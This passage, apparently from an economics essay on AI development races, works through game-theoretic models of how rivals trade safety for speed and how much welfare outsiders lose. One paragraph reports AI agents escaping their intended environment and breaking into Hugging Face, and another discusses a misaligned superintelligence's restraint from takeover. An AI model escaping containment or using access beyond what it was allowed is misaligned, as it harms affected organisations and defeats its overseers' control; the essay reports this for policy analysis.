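The same steps give an equilibrium hazard of (n − 1)v/(v + nL). A planner would choose zero hazard, which leaves total welfare of v. The results for three contestants are as follows.

| Each contestant's own loss L | Chance of catastrophe | Total welfare in equilibrium | Welfare lost | Optimum ÷ equilibrium |
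|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0.14v | 0.86v | 7.4 |
| 0.05v | 82% | 0.05v | 0.95v | 19 |
| v | 39% | −0.57v | 1.57v | −1.7 |
| 10v | 6% | −0.94v | 1.94v | −1.1 |

Equilibrium welfare passes through zero when L is about 0.085v, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare, is very large just before that point and very negative just after it. A negative value such as −1.7 doesn't mean anything. The welfare lost rises steadily as L grows, towards 2v, which is the (n − 1)v of the running model without outsiders.

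A ratio needs a meaningful zero point. Johari and Tsitsiklis have to assume that a user who gets no capacity has a utility of at least zero. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with drivers who must all cross an access road before choosing between two routes. Suppose the average trip takes 40 minutes in equilibrium and 30 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.33. If the access road adds an hour to everyone's trip, the ratio falls to 1.11, although the drivers choose the same routes and waste the same ten minutes.

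The running model has this problem too. In its baseline, total welfare is 9 at the social optimum and −87 in equilibrium. But one could just as well count the 1,000 that people stand to lose in a catastrophe as part of their initial wealth. Total welfare is then 1,009 at the optimum and 913 in equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 1.1, but the welfare lost is still 96.

Shilov and colleagues propose measuring each person's welfare from the point at which they would withdraw from the system, such as the cost at which a driver would stay at home. This is hard to apply to a shared catastrophe, because nobody can withdraw from it. An obvious substitute is to set welfare in the catastrophe to zero. In the example with three contestants, this adds 3L to welfare in every outcome, and the ratio becomes e^H, where H is the equilibrium hazard. This equals 1 divided by the chance of survival. The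 ratio is 1.65 when L equals v and only 1.07 when L is 10v, even though more welfare is lost in the second case.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, measure inefficiency without a zero point. They propose six conditions that such a measure should satisfy and show that only one measure satisfies them all, apart from the choice of unit. This measure is the average loss per person compared with the best alternative, so it is a difference rather than a ratio. Before averaging, they rescale each person's utility by the distance between that person's best and worst outcomes, counting only outcomes where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

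That rescaling avoids having to compare one person's gains with another's, but it matters a great deal in a race because it gives every person's range of outcomes the same weight, whether a contestant could lose some profit or an outsider could lose their life. The running model instead adds up losses in a common unit, so someone with more to lose counts for more. Choosing between these approaches requires a judgement about whose losses matter, whether the gap is measured by subtracting or dividing.

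### Matching the measure to the question

If the three contestants in the baseline could enforce an agreement to run at their joint optimum, that agreement would look quite different depending on how the gap is measured.

| | No agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 11% | 1% |
| Ratio to the planner's risk | 37 | 3.3 |
| Difference from the planner's risk | 10.7 points | 0.7 points |
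| Welfare lost | 96 | 3.4 |

The welfare lost is the right measure for deciding whether the agreement is worth making. The agreement recovers about 96 percent of that loss, although the remaining risk is more than three times what the planner would choose. The drop of 10 percentage points in risk is more useful for judging how much safer the agreement makes people, regardless of how the damage is valued.

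The ratio is the best measure for finding out why rivals take too much risk, because it splits into a separate factor for each cause. The 3.3 that remains after the agreement is the outsiders' factor. When risks are high, the ratio should compare hazards rather than probabilities.

The price of anarchy is useful for comparing races of different sizes, or for guaranteeing that no equilibrium is worse than some limit, provided that a catastrophe destroys only the prize. Most worries about advanced AI concern catastrophes that would destroy far more.

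## How does the gap grow with the size of the prize?

In the running model, a bigger prize makes rivals take more risk but does not change the risk they would choose together or the risk a planner would choose. With the baseline values, equilibrium risk is (9 + 2v)/300, where v is the prize, so each extra unit of prize adds two thirds of a percentage point.

| Prize v | Rivals' risk | Contestants' joint optimum | Social optimum | Rivals' risk ÷ social optimum | Welfare lost |
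|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 11% | 1% | 0.3% | 37 | 96 |
| 24 | 19% | 1% | 0.3% | 63 | 175 |

The social optima do not change with the size of the prize because the group collects the whole prize at any speed. The 3 percent in the first row comes from the hazard externality alone.

A bigger prize also makes the contestants worse off. When it doubles from 12 to 24, each contestant's expected winnings rise from 4 to 8, but its expected loss from catastrophe rises from 11 to 19. The extra speed is worth only about 0.5 to each contestant, so each is left about 3.5 worse off. By contrast, in an ordinary Tullock contest among n equal rivals for a prize v, each keeps v/n² on average, so doubling the prize doubles what each one keeps.

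All this assumes that the prize is separate from the value of speed. A firm may want to become the market leader even if that doesn't make the technology more useful. But if the prize is bigger because the technology is more valuable, the value of speed probably grows too. Doubling both v and B raises the rivals' risk to 22 percent, the joint optimum to 2 percent and the social optimum to 0.6 percent. The ratio of the rivals' risk to the social optimum stays at 37, while the difference between them in percentage points doubles.

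### When the prize is also something to lose

The straight line can't hold for large prizes, because the formula gives a risk of 100 percent at a prize of about 145 and more than 100 percent beyond that. The formula also leaves out the loss of the prize itself in a catastrophe.

The survival model used earlier to test the price of anarchy deals with both problems. In that model both optima are zero risk whatever the prize, and the equilibrium hazard is

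H = (n − 1)v/(v + nL)

The table shows the results for three contestants and L = 100.

| Prize v | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe | Each contestant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.08 | 7% | −4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | −19 |
| 300 | 1 | 63% | −26 |
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 79% | −7 |
| 10,000 | 1.94 | 86% | 393 |

The hazard approaches 2 but never reaches it, so the chance of catastrophe has a ceiling of about 86 percent. To see why, suppose that one contestant goes slightly faster. Per unit of speed, its better chance of winning is worth v(n − 1)/(nX), where X is total speed. It also adds a to the hazard, which endangers its expected share of the prize and its own loss, v/n + L. In equilibrium the two effects balance:

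v(n − 1)/(nX) = a(v/n + L)

Solving for aX gives the formula for H. When the prize is small, L makes up almost all of a contestant's potential loss. Doubling the prize then doubles the reward for speed but barely changes the potential loss, so the hazard nearly doubles. When the prize is huge, doubling it doubles the reward and nearly doubles the potential loss, so the hazard hardly changes. The hazard is at half its ceiling when the prize equals the contestants' combined loss, nL, which is 300 here.

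The expected payoffs are negative until the prize reaches about 1,180, nearly twelve times what each contestant would lose in a catastrophe. Below that point, all three would be better off with no prize.

As the prize grows, the harm keeps growing after the risk has levelled off, because a catastrophe destroys a larger prize. Without counting losses to outsiders, the three contestants together lose 157 compared with the optimum when the prize is 100, and about 1,020 when it is 1,000. Risk levels off similarly in Gan's model. As the prize rises from 25 to 50 to 75 percent of the laboratories' total value, the risk under racing rises from 49 to 75 to 81 percent, while the risk under a common rule stays near 6 percent.

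### Winning as a matter of degree

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues has no monetary prize. The enmity e takes its place, since it measures how much more a team values its own success than a rival's, on a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and the team's own success is worth 1. (This e is unrelated to the e in e^(−H).) At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

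The survival model fits this scale. Winning is worth v, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −L, so enmity, the gain from winning as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst outcomes, is v/(v + L). With L = 100, a prize of 100 gives an enmity of 0.5, and a prize of 1,000 gives about 0.91.

An earlier calculation assumed that no team knew how capable anyone was. Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where every team knows every team's capability. As before, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

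Suppose that the most capable team leads the next one by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would succeed with probability s − Δ, so its payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the lead, because its own payoff is s. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. The second team stays right behind, which stops the leader from being any safer.

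With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 60 percent. If enmity is 0.2 or lower, the leader takes no risk.

The overall risk depends on how big the lead is likely to be. With capabilities uniform between 0 and μ, a leader with capability c is ahead by more than t if all the other teams are below c − t, and adding this up over every possible c gives a probability of (1 − t/μ)^n. The average safety level is the area under this curve from t = 0 to t = e, divided by e. Subtracting it from 1 gives the risk of disaster for e up to μ:

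risk = 1 − μ[1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n+1)]/(e(n + 1))

If e is greater than μ, no lead is ever large enough for full safety, and the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

Armstrong and colleagues plot the risk for two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. At μ = 1, the formula gives risks of 67 and 42 percent for two teams and 83 and 67 percent for five, the same as their version of the formula. The table applies the formula to three teams at μ = 1, next to the earlier case where nobody knows any team's capability.

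| Prize v, if L = 100 | Enmity e | Risk if all capabilities are known | Risk if none are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.11 | 15% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 53% | 33% |
| 300 | 0.75 | 67% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 73% | 63% |
| No limit | 1 | 75% | 67% |

Risk rises quickly with the prize and then levels off, as in the survival model. The percentages depend on μ, which sets how much capability matters relative to cutting safety. Doubling μ has the same effect on risk as halving e, since only their ratio appears in the formula.

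Full safety has no downside for society in this model, so all the risk in the table is part of the gap between what the teams do and what would be best. In a model where delay harmed society, some of that risk would be worth taking.

The 2013 report suggests reducing enmity by building trust between groups, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that sharing the winnings would also lower the effective enmity in the same model.

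### A larger prize or a more decisive race

Rivals can also race harder because speed matters more to who wins, even if the prize stays the same. A variant of Tullock's rule separates this effect from that of the prize by raising each speed to a power m before taking the shares. Tullock's own rule has m = 1. A higher m makes the race more decisive, meaning a small lead has a larger effect on the odds.

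In the running model the equilibrium risk becomes [nB + m(n − 1)v]/(nL). Because m and v enter only as a product, making the race 50 percent more decisive has the same effect as making the prize 50 percent larger. Either change raises the baseline risk from 11 to 15 percent, so the two can't be told apart from the risk alone.

In the survival model, the hazard is m(n − 1)v/(v + nL). As the prize v grows, the hazard approaches a ceiling of m(n − 1), whereas a larger m raises the ceiling itself.

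| | Prize of 12 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tullock's rule, m = 1 | 7.4% | 79% |
| Prize 50 percent larger | 10.7% | 81% |
| Race 50 percent more decisive, m = 1.5 | 10.9% | 90% |

With three contestants and a small prize, this formula no longer holds when m is above 1.5, because a contestant then does better by giving up on winning than by matching the others' speed.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches almost the same expression from a different assumption about risk. Each player chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology, and only the least restricted one determines the chance of catastrophe. In the notation used here, an equilibrium requires

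m(n − 1)v/[n(v + nL)] ≤ ε

where ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when the most reckless player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. The left side is the hazard from the survival model divided by n. It measures how strongly each player is tempted to loosen its restrictions, and with a very large prize it levels off at m(n − 1)/n. It has no limit as m grows. For any prize above zero, however small, there is a level of decisiveness beyond which every player drops all restrictions.

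The players in Polborn's model may value winning differently, but in equilibrium they all choose the same level of restriction, because being more careful than the others makes nobody safer. The level of restriction they can sustain depends on the player with the most to gain from winning, so the risk can rise even if the prize grows for only one player.

Polborn uses the atomic bomb to illustrate how people value such a prize. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending mankind, which corresponds to a prize of zero in the model. He later agreed to continue if the chance of destroying the earth was no more than about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely.

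### Small leads in races between states

Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for two states developing a dangerous military technology. It keeps the rest of the model but uses the logit rule, in which a decisiveness parameter m multiplies the difference between the states' scores. As m grows without limit, the result converges to the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

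The case of two equally capable states is simple enough to solve by hand. Both states choose the same safety s, and each wins half the time. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by εm/4. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the gain is εmes/4.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its technology is more likely to cause a disaster. This costs ε/2.

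The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/(me). With an enmity e of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when m is 5 and 78 percent when m is 10. Both states choose full safety if m is about 2.2 or less. As in the running model, the result depends on the stake times the effect of speed on the odds. The stake cannot exceed 1 here unless the states would prefer a disaster to losing, but m can be any size.

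States that differ in capability are harder to analyse. If states know nothing about capabilities, or each knows only its own, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a more decisive race is always more dangerous, except where the risk is zero. If both capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher in extremely decisive races than in extremely indecisive ones. Their simulations cover part of the range between these extremes. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, m, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

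Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. A state that learns its rival's capability can find that it is too far behind for cutting corners to help, or that the race is close enough for cutting corners to decide it. In the same simulations, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues had warned that public information is more dangerous when enmity is high, but in this model that is true only when the race is decisive.

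Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the atomic bomb as a test case. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results openly. By 1942, American and British officials could estimate how long the work would take. Spending grew to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with its first test despite fears that it would ignite the atmosphere. This fits the prediction that states take more risk once extra effort has a clearer payoff. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which made winning more valuable, so the case does not separate the effect of a more decisive race from that of a larger prize.

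### When rivals can wait

In the models so far, each rival chooses its speed or safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states decide in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge rises at random through three levels, and at the top level it can deploy safely. Below that, it can deploy a powerful version that it barely understands, and at the middle level it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

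Waiting means that a small prize may cause no risk at all. Suppose that both states are at the middle level and neither deploys. Each will eventually win or lose with equal chances, so each expects a payoff of −e/2. If one of them tries the weaker version, it ends the race with probability q, either by winning or by causing a disaster. The chance of a disaster is δ. The attempt replaces an expected loss of qe/2 with a loss of δ, so it pays only if

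e·q > 2δ

With a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 50 percent chance of ending the race, a state deploys early only if enmity is above 0.04. Here again, the stake is multiplied by the chance that haste succeeds. The running model has no such threshold, because there a contestant can always gain a little by going a little faster.

Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity never makes the race safer, but it changes which races are most dangerous. At moderate enmity, a state that is behind does not deploy until it catches up, so the risk rises when the race becomes close. At high enmity, a lagging state with a reasonable chance of winning gambles on a technology it does not yet understand. The risk falls if it catches up, because it can get the same performance from a safer version. When there are several equilibria, these results use the least risky one, so they describe rivals that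 coordinate on restraint where they can.

The size of the stake also affects whether safer technology helps. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing disaster. Above 17 percent the trailing state waits, and above about 20 percent the leader waits too, unless the other state catches up, in which case both use the weaker version. Reducing the danger from 25 to 15 percent per attempt would therefore lead both states to start using the powerful version. At an enmity of 0.6, the states will use dangerous versions at higher levels of risk, so making those versions safer is more likely to reduce the total risk.

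## How does the gap grow with the number of rivals?

Adding rivals to the running model always widens the gap, but how much depends on whether we hold fixed each contestant's loss or their combined loss. The equilibrium risk is [nB + (n − 1)v]/(nL). We can raise n while keeping each contestant's loss L at 100, so that ten contestants stand to lose 1,000 between them, or while keeping their combined loss nL at 300, so that ten contestants stand to lose 30 each.

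| Contestants | Risk if each loses 100 | Joint optimum | Risk if together they lose 300 | Joint optimum | Risk ÷ joint optimum (both cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.5% | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| 3 | 11% | 1% | 11% | 1% | 11 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 0.6% | 21% | 1% | 21 |
| 10 | 13.8% | 0.3% | 46% | 1% | 46 |

The ratio in the last column is 5n − 4 in both cases, but it rises for different reasons. When each contestant loses 100, the risk levels off at 15 percent because the contest incentive depends on (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is two thirds with three contestants and never exceeds the whole prize. The ratio keeps rising because a larger group has more to lose in total, which lowers the joint optimum.

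When the combined loss stays at 300, the joint optimum stays at 1 percent, but the rivals' risk rises by 5 percentage points with every extra contestant because each has less to lose. The 46 percent risk for ten contestants is too high for the approximation R = hX to be accurate. Under the exact probability formula, if there were nine or more contestants, each would gain by going faster whatever their common speed.

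Adding contestants also affects each one's speed differently in the two cases. If each loses 100, going from two contestants to ten cuts each one's speed from 45 to about 14, although total speed rises. If they share a total loss of 300, each one's speed rises from 30 to 46. Gan finds a similar difference, depending on whether a new laboratory adds its own hazard or takes a share of the industry's. In the cases he calculates, total risk rises either way.

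### Newcomers and pieces

A fixed loss per contestant fits companies that enter a market from outside, because a newcomer's arrival doesn't reduce what the existing firms stand to lose. But the newcomer's owners and staff were probably already exposed to the catastrophe as outsiders. If so, each entry moves a loss of 100 from K to the contestants, the total stays at 1,000, and the planner still chooses a risk of 0.3 percent. The ratio of the rivals' risk to the planner's then rises only from 30 with two contestants to 46 with ten. With ten, the contestants bear the whole loss, so the joint optimum and the social optimum are the same.

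A fixed combined loss fits one industry split into pieces, as when a regulator breaks up a company and each piece keeps part of the business. Even then, it fits only the commercial part of the loss. If the owners mainly fear their own deaths, splitting the company in two doesn't halve that fear, and the first case is closer to the truth.

The effect of having fewer contestants depends on how their number is reduced. If a government closes one of the three firms in the baseline, the risk falls only from 11 to 9 percent, because the remaining two still count a loss of just 100 each. If two of the three merge instead, the merged firm counts a loss of 200 and the risk falls to about 6.3 percent, assuming it keeps both firms' private value of speed.

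The merged firm runs slower than its remaining rival and wins 39 percent of the time, down from the 67 percent its two parts won between them before the merger. It still gains about 5.3 because the risk of catastrophe is lower. The firm that stayed out gains about 8.1 because it faces the same lower risk and has a better chance of winning the prize. Each firm would therefore prefer the other two to merge.

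Without intervention, the number of contestants tends to grow. Suppose that speed has no value of its own, and that an outsider who would lose 100 in a catastrophe is deciding whether to join three contestants. If it stays out, it expects to lose 8. If it joins, the risk rises from 8 to 9 percent, but its one in four chance of the prize reduces its expected loss to 6. Each existing contestant's expected payoff falls from −4 to −6. Joining a race of ten still improves the newcomer's expected payoff by about 1. In this model, joining is always worthwhile before counting the cost of entry, so only that cost limits the number of contestants.

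### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the running model, precaution means going slower, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it competes with speed for the same resources. Their main finding is that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms raises the chance of catastrophe given that somebody reaches AGI, which they call conditional doom risk. The split shifts resources towards speed, so AGI also arrives sooner.

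The paper's abstract gives these results in words. A small model of the same kind shows how they can arise, but its formulas and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

Each of n firms puts a fraction f of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and the industry as a whole reaches AGI at a rate of 0.6f a year. The probability of catastrophe is the fraction f chosen by the firm that gets there first. That firm gets 100 if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses 50 if it is catastrophic. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

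A firm that reaches AGI can expect 100(1 − f) − 50f, or 100 − 150f. Speed is proportional to f, so multiplying this by f gives 100f − 150f². The slope, 100 − 300f, is the firm's net gain from moving slightly more into speed, after counting the harm to its own safety.

Speeding up also has a hidden cost. If the firm reaches AGI now, the race is over, and it gives up whatever it could have expected from letting the race continue. Call that V. The firm stops shifting resources when

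100 − 300f = V

V is what the firm expects when somebody reaches AGI, reduced because the date lies in the future:

V = [0.6f/(0.05 + 0.6f)] × [100(1 − f)/n − 50f]

The second bracket contains the effect of the number of firms. With more firms, each has a smaller chance of winning but still loses the full 50 in a catastrophe. This lowers V, so each firm has less to lose by ending the race quickly and moves resources from safety to speed. The table shows the solutions to the two equations.

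| Firms | Chance that AGI is catastrophic | Average years to AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 10.0 | 75 | 13.0% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 6.0 | 22 | 26.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 5.0 | 0 | 33.3% |
| 6 | 35.2% | 4.7 | −7 | 35.4% |
| 10 | 36.6% | 4.6 | −12 | 37.0% |

In the small model, the expected payoff from AGI is zero at four firms, which corresponds to the critical market size that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find.

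With more than four firms, each firm expects to lose by racing but would lose more by stopping. With six, each expects a discounted payoff of about −5.5. A firm that stopped spending on speed would give up its chance of winning while the other five kept racing, and its payoff would fall to about −13.7. Tan uses a different approach to describe a similar situation, the "suicide region", where competitive pressure makes firms deploy as fast as possible even though the expected value is negative.

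In the small model, the critical number of firms is 2 plus the prize divided by a firm's own loss, or 2 + 100/50 = 4. With the running model's prize of 12 and loss of 100, it would be about 2.1, so a race of three firms would already exceed it.

### Why extra resources change sign

The last column of the table bears on the common proposal to make AI safer by limiting each firm's computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that the effect of those resources on conditional doom risk reverses at the critical size.

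In the small model, the effect of resources on risk depends on the sign of V. More resources bring AGI closer, so firms discount it less and V moves further from zero. With two firms, V is positive, so doubling resources makes the race more valuable to be in, and firms take more care. With six firms, V is negative, so doubling resources brings an unwelcome event closer, and each firm becomes keener to be the one that wins. The change in risk is small in both cases, at most a percentage point, but limiting resources would raise the risk with two firms and lower it with six.

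In the University of Chicago account, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. The limits should come first in the small model too, because supporting a crowded field would bring AGI sooner and make it more dangerous.

These results concern how dangerous AGI is once it arrives. More resources also make it arrive sooner, so in the two-firm case a catastrophe within the next few years becomes more likely even though AGI itself becomes slightly safer. Anyone who expects outside safety research to progress in the meantime has a reason to prefer that AGI arrive later, even if it is slightly less safe.

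### Consolidation, commitment and a public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare "in some environments". In the small model, going from six firms to two reduces the chance of a catastrophic AGI from 35 to 28 percent but delays AGI by more than a year, so whether society gains depends on how much it loses by waiting.

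Commitment works in the published model because rivals slow down when one firm convincingly promises to be more careful. The same happens in the small model. If one of two firms commits to putting 25 percent of its resources into speed instead of 27.6 percent, the other cuts its share to about 27.1 percent and both end up slightly better off. Losing to a careful rival is less dangerous, so the other firm has less reason to hurry. But a firm that committed to 10 percent would be worse off than if it had promised nothing, because it would give up too much of its chance of winning.

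The running model predicts the opposite response. If one of the three contestants slows down a little, the other two speed up and cancel a bit more than a quarter of the reduction, because a rival's care makes the prize easier to win without making that rival's victory any less bad for the others. So the prediction that restraint spreads depends on the assumption that the danger comes from the winner's AGI.

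The same assumption supports a public project. If a government enters the six-firm race with as many resources as the whole industry and puts only 10 percent of them into speed, it wins about 22 percent of the time. The overall chance that AGI is catastrophic falls from 35 to 30 percent. Nearly all the improvement comes from the cases where the public project wins, since the private firms hardly change their behaviour. AGI also arrives about a year sooner, because another developer is working on it.

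### The case for several rivals

One argument for competition is that more rivals make it more likely that a careful one, such as a public project, wins. Whether this holds depends on where the danger arises. If every developer's work adds to the risk, as in the running model, a careful newcomer doesn't help. Suppose two contestants would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, speed has no value for its own sake, and the risk is 6 percent. If a third joins who is more careful because it would lose 150, the risk rises to 6.9 percent, and the newcomer wins only one time in seven. A newcomer who would lose 200 or more wouldn't race at all.

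A recent incident gives some support to the less encouraging assumption. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which led OpenAI to pause parts of its development. The danger came from a developer's work in progress and didn't depend on who would win. In the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he thinks no laboratory has solved safety well enough to go on scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would explain why someone in his position might say this while the company keeps racing, although one statement isn't enough to favor their explanation over others.

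Competition also leads rivals to cut prices and improve their products, and these gains go mostly to outsiders. If, in the running model, an industry of one firm with a loss of 300 is split into three firms, and this raises the risk from 1 to 11 percent, the welfare lost compared with the social optimum rises from about 3 to 96. Lower prices and better products would have to be worth about 93 to make up for it, nearly eight times the prize. Splitting the industry into two would require benefits of about 45. These figures depend on the invented baseline, but the benefits of competition usually shrink with each extra firm, while in this model the added welfare loss doesn't.

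The concern about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. A single company or government in control of a very powerful technology might abuse it, and the abuse could be lasting. In the running model, where a catastrophe costs 1,000, the extra 93 is equivalent to a 9 percentage point chance of something equally bad. Someone should therefore prefer three rivals if they think a permanent tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe and at least that much more likely under a sole developer. Nobody knows how to measure that difference in likelihood or how bad the tyranny would be.

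Rivals may also restrain the technology itself once it exists. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, presents a simple model by the economist Henry Thompson, who argues that a misaligned superintelligence would hold back from taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions, one of which is that people could flee to a rival superintelligence. This is a reason to have several systems at the end of the race, but having them doesn't reduce the risk that developers create by competing to get there. The argument also assumes that people could still leave.

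Competition can also make firms deploy too slowly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or wait one period to test it. Deploying first brings a larger market share. If a system proves unsafe after deployment, the firm can withdraw it, and the rival learns something about its own system because the two are similar.

When private testing is perfectly accurate, deploying early teaches the firms nothing, and they would earn more together by waiting. Competition can still push both to deploy, because each wants the first-mover advantage. When testing is poor and the two systems are nearly identical, each firm may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its experience. Then too few deploy, even when deploying together would give them the highest joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover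 advantage, the firms first deploy too early as the chance of an unsafe system rises, then hold back too much, and finally both wait, which is also what they would choose together.

Part of the rush can also be self-fulfilling. In some cases there is one equilibrium where both firms wait and another where both deploy, each only because it fears the other will. Adding a second firm can therefore cause a race to deploy that neither wants.

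The middle stage, where rivals are too cautious, depends on someone surviving a failure and learning from it. That can happen with a faulty product that a company can recall, or with a driverless car, which Choi and colleagues give as another application, but not with a catastrophe that also reaches the rival who waited.

Merging firms may also leave the most important rival in place. *Should there be just one western AGI project* weighs a single Western project against several. A single project would remove racing between Western companies and might be easier to protect from theft, but it is unclear whether it would make the United States speed up or slow down in its race with China. In the running model, if the three contestants are two American firms and one Chinese firm, merging the American firms still leaves a risk of about 6.3 percent, compared with 1 percent at the joint optimum.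 Reaching the joint optimum would take an agreement between the two countries.

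## How much of the loss falls on the public and on future generations?

Even an agreement among all contestants in every country would leave out the people who are not in the race. In the baseline of the running model, the race causes a welfare loss of 96, of which outsiders bear about 75, or 78 percent, although they would suffer only 70 percent of the damage in a catastrophe. The contestants' share of the welfare loss is smaller than their share of the damage because a third of their own extra expected loss is offset by the benefit of extra speed, which is worth nothing to outsiders.

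The outsiders' loss K is the least certain number in the model. The table shows the effect of changing K while each contestant's own loss L stays at 100.

| Outsiders' loss K | Total loss | Social optimum | Extra cost to outsiders | Extra cost to contestants | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 0 | 23 | 0% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 75 | 21 | 78% |
| 2,700 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 294 | 19 | 94% |
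| 9,700 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,064 | 15 | 99% |

The rivals take a risk of 11 percent in every row because each weighs only its own loss L. A larger K lowers the risk society should accept and makes the same behaviour more harmful, but it gives no rival a reason to slow down.

Losses to the public and future generations also make an agreement among the contestants less satisfactory. If the total loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, cutting the risk from 11 percent to the contestants' joint optimum of 1 percent recovers 92 percent of the lost welfare. But the remaining welfare loss is 86, about seven times the prize, compared with 3.4 in the baseline.

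Contestants may of course care about the public. Suppose that each counts a fraction α of the outsiders' losses as its own. The equilibrium risk becomes

R = [nB + (n − 1)v]/[n(L + αK)]

With α at 1 percent, the baseline risk falls only from 11 to 10.3 percent. If K is 9,700, the same slight concern halves the risk to 5.6 percent. A little altruism therefore reduces the risk much more when the public has more to lose. Even if each contestant in the baseline counted all 1,000 of the damage but still wanted to win, the risk would be 1.1 percent, nearly four times the social optimum.

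### A 1 percent risk in dollars

Governments put a price on small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more when they assess safety policies.

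At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A 1 percent chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. If an AI company is worth $1 trillion, a round figure for comparison, the same chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 billion for its shareholders. The public's expected loss is 3,400 times as large, without counting anyone outside the United States. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a liability claim could not take more than that from it.

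If the contestants were three such companies, counting only their own market value, outsiders would lose about 1,100 times as much as the contestants, compared with 2.3 times in the baseline. Outsiders with nothing to gain from speed would need a risk of about 0.001 percent in a case where the contestants would agree on 1 percent.

The value of a statistical life measures how people trade money against small risks, so it may be unreliable for a 1 percent risk and cannot be used for near-certain death. It values a 1 percent risk at $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). Jones replies that output is an annual figure, while the value of life covers perhaps 40 or more remaining years.

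He also draws a comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in responding to it. Jones then asks what share s of output a country should spend each year on reducing the risk from AI. In his model the answer satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

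The first term is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests a cautious value of 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its output.

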